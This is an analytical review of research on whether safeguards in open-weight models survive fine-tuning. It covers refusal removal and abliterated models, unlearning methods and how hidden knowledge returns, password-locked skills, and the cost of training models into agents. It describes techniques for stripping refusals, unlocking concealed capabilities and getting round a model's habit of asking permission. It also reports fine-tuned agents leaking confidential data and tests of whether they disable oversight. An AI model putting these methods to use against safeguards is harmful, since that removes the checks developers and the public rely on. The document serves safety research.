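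Hahm and colleagues then made the trained Llama agent start each response with "I can't". On harmful web tasks, it went from refusing none to refusing all of them, which fits the idea that agent training changes the opening of a response and leaves the rest of the refusal behaviour in place. On harmful code tasks, the refusal rate rose only from 2.6 to 11.1 percent, so the changed opening can't fully explain the loss of refusals. The forced opening also cut the agent's success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. They propose adding better-chosen opening words while the model runs, but anyone who has the weights can leave those words out.

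*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested behaviour closer to agency. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 invented records of an agent using tools, then ran it through a staged scenario where it could leak confidential information. The original model leaked in 4.6 percent of runs. After training on records that contained hostile actions, such as shutting down another agent's process, it leaked in 24.9 percent. Training on the same records with the hostile actions deleted gave nearly the same rate, 24.6 percent. Even records that another model had written as harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5 percent, though a public collection of tool-use examples raised it only to 7.3 percent.

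The same models were also tested for scheming, including whether an agent would disable its own oversight. None did so, before or after fine-tuning, though with 100 runs per test the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Dixit's leaking result comes from one prompt and one model, so the exact percentages may not mean much. But the contrast between the leaking and scheming results suggests that ordinary agent training can make a model behave worse in one setting without making it work against oversight in general.

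### Would a habit of asking last longer?

None of these experiments tested how long a model trained to ask for permission or accept being shut down keeps doing so when it is fine-tuned further. Any conclusion about the coding model is therefore an inference.

The model's habit of stopping to ask "Shall I continue?" has a lot in common with a refusal. The model can still carry on with the task, and the question is a short, recognisable phrase, much like "I cannot". Fine-tuning on records of uninterrupted work should make the phrase less likely wherever the model would normally use it.

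Harmless data may wear down this habit of stopping faster than it wears down refusals. A dataset like Alpaca contains few harmful requests, so it doesn't directly contradict what the model learned about them. But nearly every demonstration of an agent completing a task would contradict the habit of stopping. A company that fine-tuned the coding model on records of its own finished projects might remove the limit by accident. Accepting shutdown is probably more like refusals, because ordinary work records rarely include an attempt to shut the agent down.

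On the other hand, a model has many chances to stop and ask during a long project. If fine-tuning lowers the chance of stopping to 2 percent at each action, the model has only about a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 actions without stopping. A harmful question needs only one compliant answer, so the habit of asking could look much more durable than a refusal when measured by how often a job runs uninterrupted. But the few remaining stops wouldn't delay anyone for long, because a scaffold can automatically reply "continue".

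A model trained to decline long projects outright would more closely resemble the models in the refusal experiments. Someone holding the weights would have to get it to start, and fine-tuning on a few examples of starting might be enough. How well it then did the work would depend on its skill.

### Altered models in circulation

People outside research laboratories also remove refusals, and many share the resulting models. Casper and colleagues estimate that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. More exact counts differ because they measure different things.

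*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories, with 43.1 million recorded downloads up to September 2025. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of these models may have intact safeguards. One person can also download a model many times, so the number of downloads isn't the number of users. For comparison, one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, alone had 38.4 million downloads, and Hugging Face hosted over 2 million models.

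Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models on 50 unsafe requests. These models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, while five unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent. This at least shows that the labels are often accurate.

Lin and colleagues arrived at a higher figure, 11,598, by tracing the models and training data from which other models were derived. But they counted models without safeguards, including some that never had any, so their figure is not a count of removed refusals. The most downloaded model they counted, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads and never had safeguards.

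Abliteration seems to have made removing refusals much more common. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Free software now automates the method, and a run can take only a few minutes. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly wider set of labels. Hugging Face took down one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Both totals are lower than Sokhansanj's from the year before because the search terms are narrower, so they don't show a decline.

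It is harder to find out what people do with the models, because most people run them on their own machines. Lin and colleagues could study services built on them, and found 52 websites and 229 open-source applications that used models without safeguards. Most were for uncensored chat, erotic role-play and storytelling, but some offered help with hacking or malicious code. NPR's examples include a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. NPR also mentions legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks. The evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal, and the number of websites and applications gives little indication of how much harm the models cause.

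They are also weak evidence about limits on agency, because the search terms pick out models with missing refusals. A coding model retrained to stop asking for approval would probably carry none of these labels. Still, at least one altered model is marketed partly for its agent abilities. A start-up called Abliteration began selling a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, within about a month of the original's release, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The company says it removed the built-in refusals and kept the model's reasoning, programming and agent abilities, and it offers the model for offensive hacking and for testing agents. This is the seller's own description, but it is consistent with the experiments, in which removing a refusal usually left the underlying skills in place.

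## Does a capability removed after training come back?

Removed knowledge usually comes back after a little fine-tuning, because most unlearning methods hide it but leave it in the weights. This is discouraging for developers who hoped that unlearning would last much longer than a trained refusal. It is less clear what this means for agency, because nearly all the experiments removed facts, and two from 2026 that dealt with agents didn't test whether fine-tuning reverses the change.

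### How unlearning works

The developer starts with a finished model and collects two sets of examples. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as texts on hazardous biology, and the retain set covers what it should keep. Training then lowers a combined loss. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write most methods in roughly this form:

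J = λ₁ × L(forget) + λ₂ × L(retain)

L(retain) is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so it rises if the model gets worse at something it should keep. L(forget) falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The two λs set the relative weights of these losses.

The methods differ mostly in L(forget). Gradient ascent, one of the earliest, reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training lowers −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a text, while gradient ascent lowers log p for texts in the forget set. Because log p has no lower limit, training keeps lowering it long after the model has stopped producing those texts, and this damages other abilities.

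Negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same text. The strength of each push is proportional to

r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = p / p₀

and β is a positive constant. This is one half at the start and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes unlikely.

A third method, RMU, trains the model's internal activity towards a fixed random pattern on forget texts and keeps the activity unchanged on retain texts.

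All of these losses measure what the model computes or writes when given text it is meant to forget, not what knowledge remains in its weights. Training can lower the loss either by removing the knowledge or by keeping the model from using it. The latter probably takes a smaller change, much as opening with an apology was the smallest change that made a model refuse.

### Telling removal from concealment

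Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Governments founded the World Health Organization in 1948. Had they founded it in 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the trained weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights it produces would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation. In symbols, if Y is the year, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process,

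I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly compute whether unlearned facts remain in a large language model's weights, so Deeb and Roger approximate the answer. They make the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, fine-tune it on some of them, and test it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the other answers return, they must have been in the weights all along.

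They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of 20th-century events and questions about hazardous science. In each run they retrained the model on 628 facts and quizzed it on 157 others. They scored the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

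For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method. That figure is for unlearned models that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on the retain set, but stronger unlearning barely helped. When the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25 percent, about the level of guessing, retraining still brought back most of the dates. They also retrained a model that other researchers had protected with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much accuracy as from the unprotected original.

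To check whether more selective hiding could defeat the test, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid the birthdays of some invented people while still giving those of others. They trained the dates into the first half of the network and did the unlearning only in the second half, so they knew the first half still held them. Unlearning cut accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35 percent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 percent.

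Deeb and Roger got the opposite result when they taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them normally. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 percent, which is probably little better than guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 percent after the same retraining. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse.

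This exception might matter for agency, because today's agents learn much of their competence late, in reinforcement learning. If late training is easier to erase than pretraining, a developer might be able to erase agentic skill more thoroughly than knowledge of biology. But the evidence comes from a single set of made-up birthdays, and training an agent changes a model far more than teaching it a list of dates. A developer that wants to reverse its own agent training could also more simply release the checkpoint from before that training began.

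### How many steps it takes

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares how long existing defences last on the same 8-billion-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned each version of the model on hazardous biology and counted the training steps until it scored above 60 percent on a biology quiz. They repeated this at five settings for how much each step changes the weights. The table shows results for some of the methods at the gentlest, middle and strongest settings.

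| Version of the model | Score at the start | Steps, gentlest | Steps, middle | Steps, strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 33 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 | 46 | 46 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 22.7% | over 510 | 90 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 76 | 66 |

At the strongest setting, the untouched model needed 10 steps to pass 60 percent. The version whose biology knowledge RMU was meant to remove needed 23, so RMU added 13 steps. TAR, which also did best among the tamper-resistant models in TamperBench, added 56.

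The gentlest setting looks much better for the defender. After 510 steps the TAR version had risen only from 29.0 to 30.7 percent. That could help against someone who fine-tunes a model lightly and restores the knowledge by accident. It does nothing against an attacker, who will try several settings and keep the one that works. (A model whose makers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data held out longer than these, and Rosati and colleagues' own defence blocked ordinary fine-tuning altogether, although they prove that an informed attacker can get around it.)

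The untouched row also shows a weakness in the measure. The original model scored only 48.2 percent, so a version that passes 60 percent has learned something new as well as recovering what it lost. Similarly, Deeb and Roger object to step counts because they can't show by themselves whether the information was hidden or taught again. They are right if the question is what the weights contain. But the number of steps is closer to what matters to a developer worried about theft, since a thief can use the knowledge either way.

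The quiz is the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Xu and colleagues point out that it measures question answering, not harmful action. A model that scores above 60 percent picks the right option more often than it did before, but the score doesn't show whether it could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. The score is even weaker evidence about agency, because choosing among listed answers involves no sequence of actions.

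### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

In unlearning experiments, it is often unclear how much of a skill is left to recover. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding skills. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion weights to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the skill without the password. These models are a good stand-in for one whose developer believes it has removed a skill but has only hidden it.

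For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the skill. Demonstrations from one group of problems also restored performance on other groups, even when the groups were easy to tell apart, and sometimes restored skills locked with a different password. Someone holding the weights therefore wouldn't need examples of everything they wanted the model to do.

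A few demonstrations didn't suffice in some other cases:

- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, recovery took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that an answer of one letter tells the model little and is easy to memorise.
- On code critiques, where the model had to explain what was wrong with a program, scores rose quickly and then stopped short of the hidden level. The model probably couldn't imitate the reference critiques well. When the researchers trained it on critiques in the style of the hidden skill, the gap closed.
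- With demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but still below its own hidden level, and more demonstrations didn't help.

When researchers had only poor demonstrations but could tell good answers from bad ones, they started with those demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the skill, provided the demonstrations weren't too poor. That condition makes sense because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. If a locked model finishes a long coding project once in 10,000 attempts, the attacker must pay for about 10,000 long attempts to get each success that training can reward.

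Later researchers have tried to make concealment harder to undo. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier password-locked models as easy to unlock through prompting and further training, and builds versions that better resist both. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning quickly reversed the effect in models trained to resist recovery by reinforcement learning.

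If the developer of the coding model concealed its ability to work overnight, these results suggest that a few good records of overnight work might bring it back. Such records are long and full of information, like the programs, where one example was enough to unlock a hidden skill. Someone holding the weights could produce them with any capable agent already on the market. The main doubt is whether the coding model could imitate another agent's records closely enough, since poor imitation seems to be what went wrong with the critiques. The ability would be harder to recover if the developer were far ahead of its rivals, because nobody else could supply demonstrations as good as the hidden skill.

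### Removing actions

Fewer studies have tried to remove skills that agents use. In one experiment described in a survey by Xu and colleagues, a method called ToolDelete made a 7-billion-weight model forget how to use a fifth of its tools. Its score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the other tools stayed at about 73 and its general performance fell by one point. So a developer can apparently suppress one practical skill without much harm to similar ones. According to the survey, the evidence consists of tests of the remaining skills and of whether an outsider could detect traces of the deleted training data, neither of which shows how quickly the skill would return.

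In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) try to remove whole sequences of actions. They imagine an agent that learned a household chore from a poisoned example, in which it also runs the microwave for no reason. Running a microwave is harmless in itself, and deleting that action everywhere would spoil other chores. They want the agent to forget the poisoned sequence but still complete the chore.

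Their method builds on a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries a task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. They slip the unwanted sequence into the group as if the model had produced it, and give it a reward lower than that of the worst real attempt. With real rewards r₁, r₂, … of mean μ and standard deviation σ, the unwanted sequence gets

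reward f = min(rᵢ) − δ, and a push of max((f − μ) / σ, −λ),

where δ and λ are positive constants. The push is always negative, so the sequence becomes less likely. The limit −λ matters when all the real attempts score the same. In that case σ is close to zero, and without the limit one unwanted sequence would swamp the rest of the training.

The test used a model with 3 billion weights in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The table shows the results of targeting 650 chores that involve cleaning an object.

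| Method | Exact repeats of the unwanted sequence | Success on cleaning chores | Success on other chores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.9% | 91.5% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 0.9% | 76.6% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 1.2% | 85.6% |
| Shi and Wang's method | 1.4% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

Shi and Wang's method does much better by their own standard, because the agent no longer performs the sequence but still does the cleaning. The NPO row is more relevant to limiting agency. NPO removed the agent's ability to complete multi-step cleaning chores and left its success on other chores almost unchanged, even though cleaning an apple and heating an apple share most of their actions. The same thing happened with heating and cooling chores. This is some evidence that a developer can remove an agent's ability to complete a long task while keeping its ability to do the individual steps.

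This isn't strong evidence. The example chores in the paper take four to six actions, while an overnight coding job might take hundreds. The NPO agent also had to lose the ability to do only one type of chore among several of similar length, whereas the coding model would have to lose the ability to do long jobs in general but still be able to do the short tasks that make them up. Training may also have only suppressed the ability, not removed it. Shi and Wang call recovery through fine-tuning a practically important question and leave it for future work.

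*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that removed knowledge can return without any training. Chen and colleagues made models forget facts about famous people, then gave them tools such as web search. In an 8-billion-weight model, an unlearning method called NPO cut the score on the forgotten facts from 58.2 to 28.3. With tools, the score rose to 86.0, close to the original model's 86.7 with tools. Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in simulated tool environments to train the model not to look up the forgotten facts. This lowered its score with tools to 33.8. In a 4-billion-weight model, the same training left the use of tools for other purposes mostly intact.

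This second round of training adds a disposition on top of the removal, and instructions can partly override that disposition. When the researchers told the 4-billion-weight model to retrieve information before answering, its score on the forgotten facts rose from 47.5 to 59.6. The attacker in their experiments chooses the prompts and tools but doesn't retrain the model, so the results don't show how long the training would last against someone who did.

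A scaffold could similarly help restore agency. If unlearning had damaged the coding model's ability to keep track of a plan, someone holding the weights could have the scaffold store the plan in a file, show the model the next item, and prompt it for one edit at a time. The model would then need only the skills for short tasks, which the developer had deliberately kept. This would probably restore only part of the lost agency, since a scaffold can't supply all of an agent's competence.

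### Would removed agency come back as fast?

None of these experiments removed general agency from a capable model and then measured whether it came back. Xu and colleagues cover research up to late August 2026, and the agent studies they list remove particular tools, tasks, memories or facts. The phrase "agent unlearning" can mislead, because Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, use it to mean deleting private information from an agent's weights, memory and tools, and they aim to keep the agent as competent as before.

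The test that exposed hidden facts would also be hard to apply to a capability such as coding. It relies on facts that can't be inferred from one another, and Deeb and Roger say it doesn't cover such capabilities. If someone with the weights fine-tuned the coding model on 100 long projects and it then completed a different one, it might have recovered a hidden skill or learned the skill from the 100 examples. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to give the same training to a comparable model that never had the skill. If the unlearned model improved much faster, unlearning had only hidden the skill.

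Agency might return more slowly than facts, at least in a usable form, because small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose the original model gets each action right 99.9 percent of the time, the retrained model gets 99 percent right, and one wrong action ruins a job. The two would score almost the same on a test of single actions. On jobs of 100 actions, the original would succeed about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰) and the retrained model about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). A few dozen fine-tuning steps might therefore restore a model that can start a long project but can't be trusted to finish it. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller.

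On the other hand, unlearning has to leave much more intact when it targets agency, because a supervised assistant still needs most of the short skills that make up a long project. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of long projects would only have to teach the model to combine those skills.

Even perfect unlearning would give the coding model only limited protection. A holder whose copy has truly lost its agency can still train it as they would a model that never had any. Unless the developer also finds a way to make the model resist training, unlearning can add at most roughly the work of teaching a model to act as an agent from the beginning.

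## How cheaply can a model be trained to act as an agent?

Training a model to act as an agent on short programming jobs can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Training one for long projects appears to cost far more. In the best recent experiment, a fine-tuned model completed most short bug-fixing tasks but failed more than 90 percent of long tasks. Some researchers report success with as few as 78 training examples, but their model could already act as an agent before that training.

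### What a chat model already has

An agent has to plan, use tools, recover from errors and keep going until the job is done. A capable chat model can already do much of this one step at a time. It can write a plan for fixing a bug when a user asks, and it can often suggest the cause of an error message the user pastes in. It may still make a poor agent because it has had little practice doing these steps in sequence without a user prompting each one.

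Tool use is probably the easiest part to add. The model writes a short text in a fixed format, such as a command and a file name, and the scaffold carries it out. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SERA* that a model that can't produce this format reliably can't work as a coding agent. But many chat models already can, and Shen and colleagues chose their starting model partly for that reason.

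Writing a plan is easier than sticking to it. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes GLM-4.6, a capable open-weight model, working on a bug in the web framework Django. The model spent several turns in unrelated parts of the code, then got around a configuration error with an oversimplified test script. This is a single case, but it shows how a model that can program can still fail to stay on task.

Error recovery and persistence seem to depend on what the training examples contain. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on records of a stronger model working at a command line. They cut the records off at different lengths, then gave each resulting agent eight attempts at every task in a command-line benchmark.

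| Records cut off after | Training time | Successful attempts | Of these, after recovering from an error | Tasks solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 10 hours | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| 8,000 tokens | 22 hours | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 tokens | 35 hours | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 tokens | 51 hours | 110 | 83 | 26 |

The agent trained on the shortest records tended to stop too early. Its examples rarely reached the later part of a job, where the stronger model noticed and fixed its mistakes. The agent trained on the longest records tended to go on too long, taking more turns to reach about the same number of successes. A developer could therefore probably make a model less persistent by training it on only the beginnings of jobs. Someone with the weights could reverse this by training it on longer records, though each example would cost more.

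An agent also has to keep track of what it has changed. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pretrained model could work out what a file looks like after a long series of edits. After 10 billion tokens of further training, the model got about 1 percent of the files exactly right. When half of those tokens came from the edit histories of ordinary software projects, it got 30 percent right. So some of what an agent needs can come from data that contains no agents, although Singhal and colleagues warn that tests like this didn't reliably predict how good an agent the model would become.

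### The scaffold loop

Everything else comes from the scaffold. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write the usual loop as a formula. Let p be the standing instructions, q the task, and hₜ the record of everything that has happened in the first t rounds. The scaffold sends all of this to the model, which replies with some reasoning r and an action a:

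(rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | p, q, hₜ)

where P is the model's probability for each possible reply. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the reply and the result to the record, and calls the model again. It stops when the model declares the job finished or reaches a limit on rounds.

Suppose the coding model has to fix a failing test. In the first round it requests the test file, and the scaffold adds the file to the record. In the second it requests the function being tested, in the third it edits that function, and in the fourth it runs the test again. If the test still fails, the scaffold adds the new error message to the record, and the fifth round starts from there. The weights don't change between rounds, so anything the model needs later has to be in the record.

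The loop gives the model a memory, a way to act and, by calling it repeatedly, a crude kind of persistence, but it can't provide the judgement to decide what to try next or whether the job is finished.

Putting examples in the prompt helps a lot, though. Gupta and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands through simulated email, payment, shopping and other apps. Adding the record of one similar, already solved errand to the prompt raised the success rate by 29 points with no training, compared with 13 points for a fixed example written by hand. With better-chosen examples, the agent was competitive with most of those that other researchers had trained for the benchmark. The examples make the agent more expensive to run because the model rereads them in every round, and each extra record added about 100,000 tokens on average. The approach also needs a solved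 task that resembles the new one, which is likely to be available for errands but much less likely for an overnight project on unfamiliar code.

The loop itself becomes harder to run as the number of rounds grows. If each round adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a model that can take in 256,000 tokens at once runs out of room after about 256 rounds. The model also rereads the record each round, so its total reading over n rounds is roughly 1,000 × n²/2 tokens, which is 5 million for 100 rounds and 500 million for 1,000. Scaffolds can reuse earlier computation to save money. They can also summarise or drop old parts of the record, but then the model has to work from an incomplete account of what it did.

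### 78 demonstrations

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIMI* that models learn to act autonomously from a few carefully chosen demonstrations rather than from large amounts of data. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on 78 records of long coding and research jobs. Its score on AgencyBench, a benchmark of similar jobs, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 percent. When they used an existing collection of 10,000 records instead, the score reached only 47.8 percent.

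GLM-4.5 was already an agent before the experiment began, so the 78 demonstrations improved an existing agent rather than creating one. Its developers' report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes training on large-scale synthetic records of agents at work, followed by millions of fine-tuning samples, some of them for agent tasks, and reinforcement learning. The released model solved 64.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. If so few demonstrations worked as well on any capable model, a limit on agency would offer very little protection once the weights were out, but this experiment doesn't show that they would.

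The benchmark is also small and similar to the training data. It has ten tasks, each with several parts, and some of the same researchers made it. One task is to build a game of Gomoku, a board game, in stages. Xiao and colleagues' example of the kind of request they used also asks for a Gomoku game, built in five stages from a simple board to a strong computer opponent. If the 78 requests included this example, the model had practised part of the test.

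Seven other tests give a better idea of how far the improvement extends. Xiao and colleagues ran them with and without the command-line scaffold they had used to record the demonstrations.

| Test | GLM-4.5 | After 78 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgencyBench | 45.1 | 73.5 |
| Average of seven other tests, with the scaffold | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Average of the same seven tests, without the scaffold | 48.7 | 50.0 |

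(They report a higher average with the scaffold, 57.2, but it includes AgencyBench. The middle row leaves AgencyBench out.)

On these tests, the original model did worse with the scaffold than without it, and training on the demonstrations recovered about half of the difference. It looks like the model got used to a particular scaffold. That could also explain part of the jump on AgencyBench, and part of the poor result from the 10,000 records, which came from elsewhere. But most of the seven tests involve fairly short problems, so they could miss a real improvement on long ones.

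The demonstrations were hard to get. Four PhD students worked alongside GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, and repeated each job until it succeeded. *daVinci-Agency* tried something similar without a stronger teacher. GLM-4.6 produced 239 long records itself, averaging 116 tool calls each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on them. Its average over six tests rose from 44.1 to 47.5 percent. The same records took Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, from 28.0 to 29.2 percent. Two collections of around 60,000 records made GLM-4.6 worse, so Xiao and colleagues seem to be right that quality matters more than quantity. But GLM-4.6's gain of about three points was much smaller than the earlier gain of 28.

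LIMI is therefore better evidence about hidden or discouraged agency than about missing agency. If the coding model's developer had only trained it to stop and ask, the model would still have its skill, as the password-locked models did, and a few dozen good records might well be enough to make it act as an agent.

### What the 78 demonstrations cost

The demonstrations averaged 42,400 tokens, so together they contain about 3.3 million. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, and that smaller number is the one that counts in the rule of thumb of 6ND operations. One pass through the data therefore takes about

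6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

GLM-4.5's developers trained it on 23 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, which comes to

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (23 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The fine-tuning takes about one seven-millionth of that computation. A modern data-centre processor could plausibly sustain 400 trillion useful operations per second, and at that rate it would finish in under half an hour. Shen and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $2 per processor-hour, so the computing would cost about a dollar.

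Nobody could do it for a dollar. The rule of thumb leaves out the computation for comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which is minor for short texts but would more than double the total here. Memory is a bigger problem. The chips have to hold all 355 billion weights, including those that a given token doesn't use, and full fine-tuning typically needs about 16 bytes for each. That is 5.7 terabytes, or about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Low-rank adapters would considerably reduce the memory needed. The attacker would also make several passes through the data and probably need several attempts to find settings that work.

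The demonstrations would probably cost the most. If each took a PhD student half a day, 78 of them would take 39 working days. An attacker with access to a good agent could have it produce the demonstrations unattended, though their quality might be lower.

A reasonable guess for the total cost might be $10,000. At the same $2 an hour, the original training would have cost about $6 million in computing alone, so the realistic ratio between the two costs is closer to one in 600 than one in seven million. A small company or a determined individual could still afford $10,000.

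### Teaching models that were not agents

A holder whose model lacks the skill has to do more. Shen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI give the clearest recent figures. They started with Qwen3-32B, which could already call tools but was a weak coding agent, solving 24.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning it on records produced by GLM-4.6, without any reinforcement learning, raised its score to 49.5 percent. Beating earlier models whose makers had published everything cost about $2,000, including the cost of producing the records. Matching Devstral Small 2, a strong open-weight coding model, cost about $9,000. Shen and colleagues estimate that reaching the same level by reinforcement learning would cost 26 times as much.

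Part of the saving came from not checking the recorded work. In tests with records from another model, GLM-4.5-Air, training on unverified records worked about as well as training on verified ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a failed attempt shows how to search through code and turn an intention into an edit. Someone trying to restore agency could therefore skip verification, one of the more laborious steps.

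Reinforcement learning is more expensive but still affordable. *Glasseek* (2026) turned a model with 9 billion weights into an agent that searches the web. Fine-tuning on examples took about 240 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), and reinforcement learning took about 1,536. At $2 per GPU-hour, both stages together cost roughly $3,600. The reinforcement learning took only 100 steps, but the model attempted tasks 12,800 times during those steps.

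All of these models had good general abilities to begin with. The developer of *talkie-1930-coder* started with a model that lacked them. It had 13 billion weights and, according to its makers, talkie-lm, was trained only on English text published before 1931, which would have included no computer programs. After fine-tuning on 100,000 records of coding agents, it solved about 20 of a set of 446 SWE-bench problems (4.48 percent).

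It is remarkable that the model solved any, but it would be useless as an agent. The lack of modern text may not be the main reason, since Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* page gives a score of only 5.75 percent for a similar model pretrained on the modern web and then given similar agent training. Agent training apparently can't make up for a weak base model, and both models had much less pretraining than current ones. The 1930 version was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a ninetieth of GLM-4.5's total.

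Singhal and colleagues tested the opposite combination, a strong model with almost no agent interactions in its pretraining, as its technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), confirms. The model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion for each token. After fine-tuning on 33 billion tokens, mostly aimed at agent work, it solved 71.3 percent of SWE-bench Verified, more than GLM-4.5 solved a year earlier with all its agent training. By the 6ND rule, the fine-tuning took about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or a few thousand dollars' worth of computing under ideal conditions. The data are harder to obtain than the computing, since 33 billion tokens is 10,000 times the amount in LIMI.

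The model's skill depended heavily on the scaffold. It scored 71.3 percent in OpenHands, the scaffold NVIDIA normally uses for this test, but averaged 54.8 percent in five others. This variation matters less to a thief, who can use the scaffold that works best, than to a company selling an agent to customers who use many different ones.

### A seven-figure attack

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget and trained the larger version of gpt-oss with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its other abilities intact.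 They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a system to find hidden text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges it hadn't seen. It scored slightly higher than the original model, but within the margin of error, and lower than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time. They also ran tests on five simulated networks, where an attack requires a sequence of steps. Every model they tried, including o3, scored zero on these unless it got hints.

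They also fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, and had it propose several actions at each step and pick the best. Neither method worked any better, and neither added more than four percentage points. Letting the model retry worked better in principle, but they estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them.

The model's failures were mostly unrelated to hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. Practice at hacking didn't fix these problems, which didn't surprise Wallace and colleagues because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in general agent skills.

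The small gain from even a large budget doesn't show that limits on agency would hold, because OpenAI hadn't limited the agency of gpt-oss. The attack therefore had no hidden or neglected agentic skill to bring out. A developer that deliberately held back agentic training would leave more room for improvement. The biology results fit this explanation. Scores there rose substantially on several tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing and because the researchers trained it to use a web browser.

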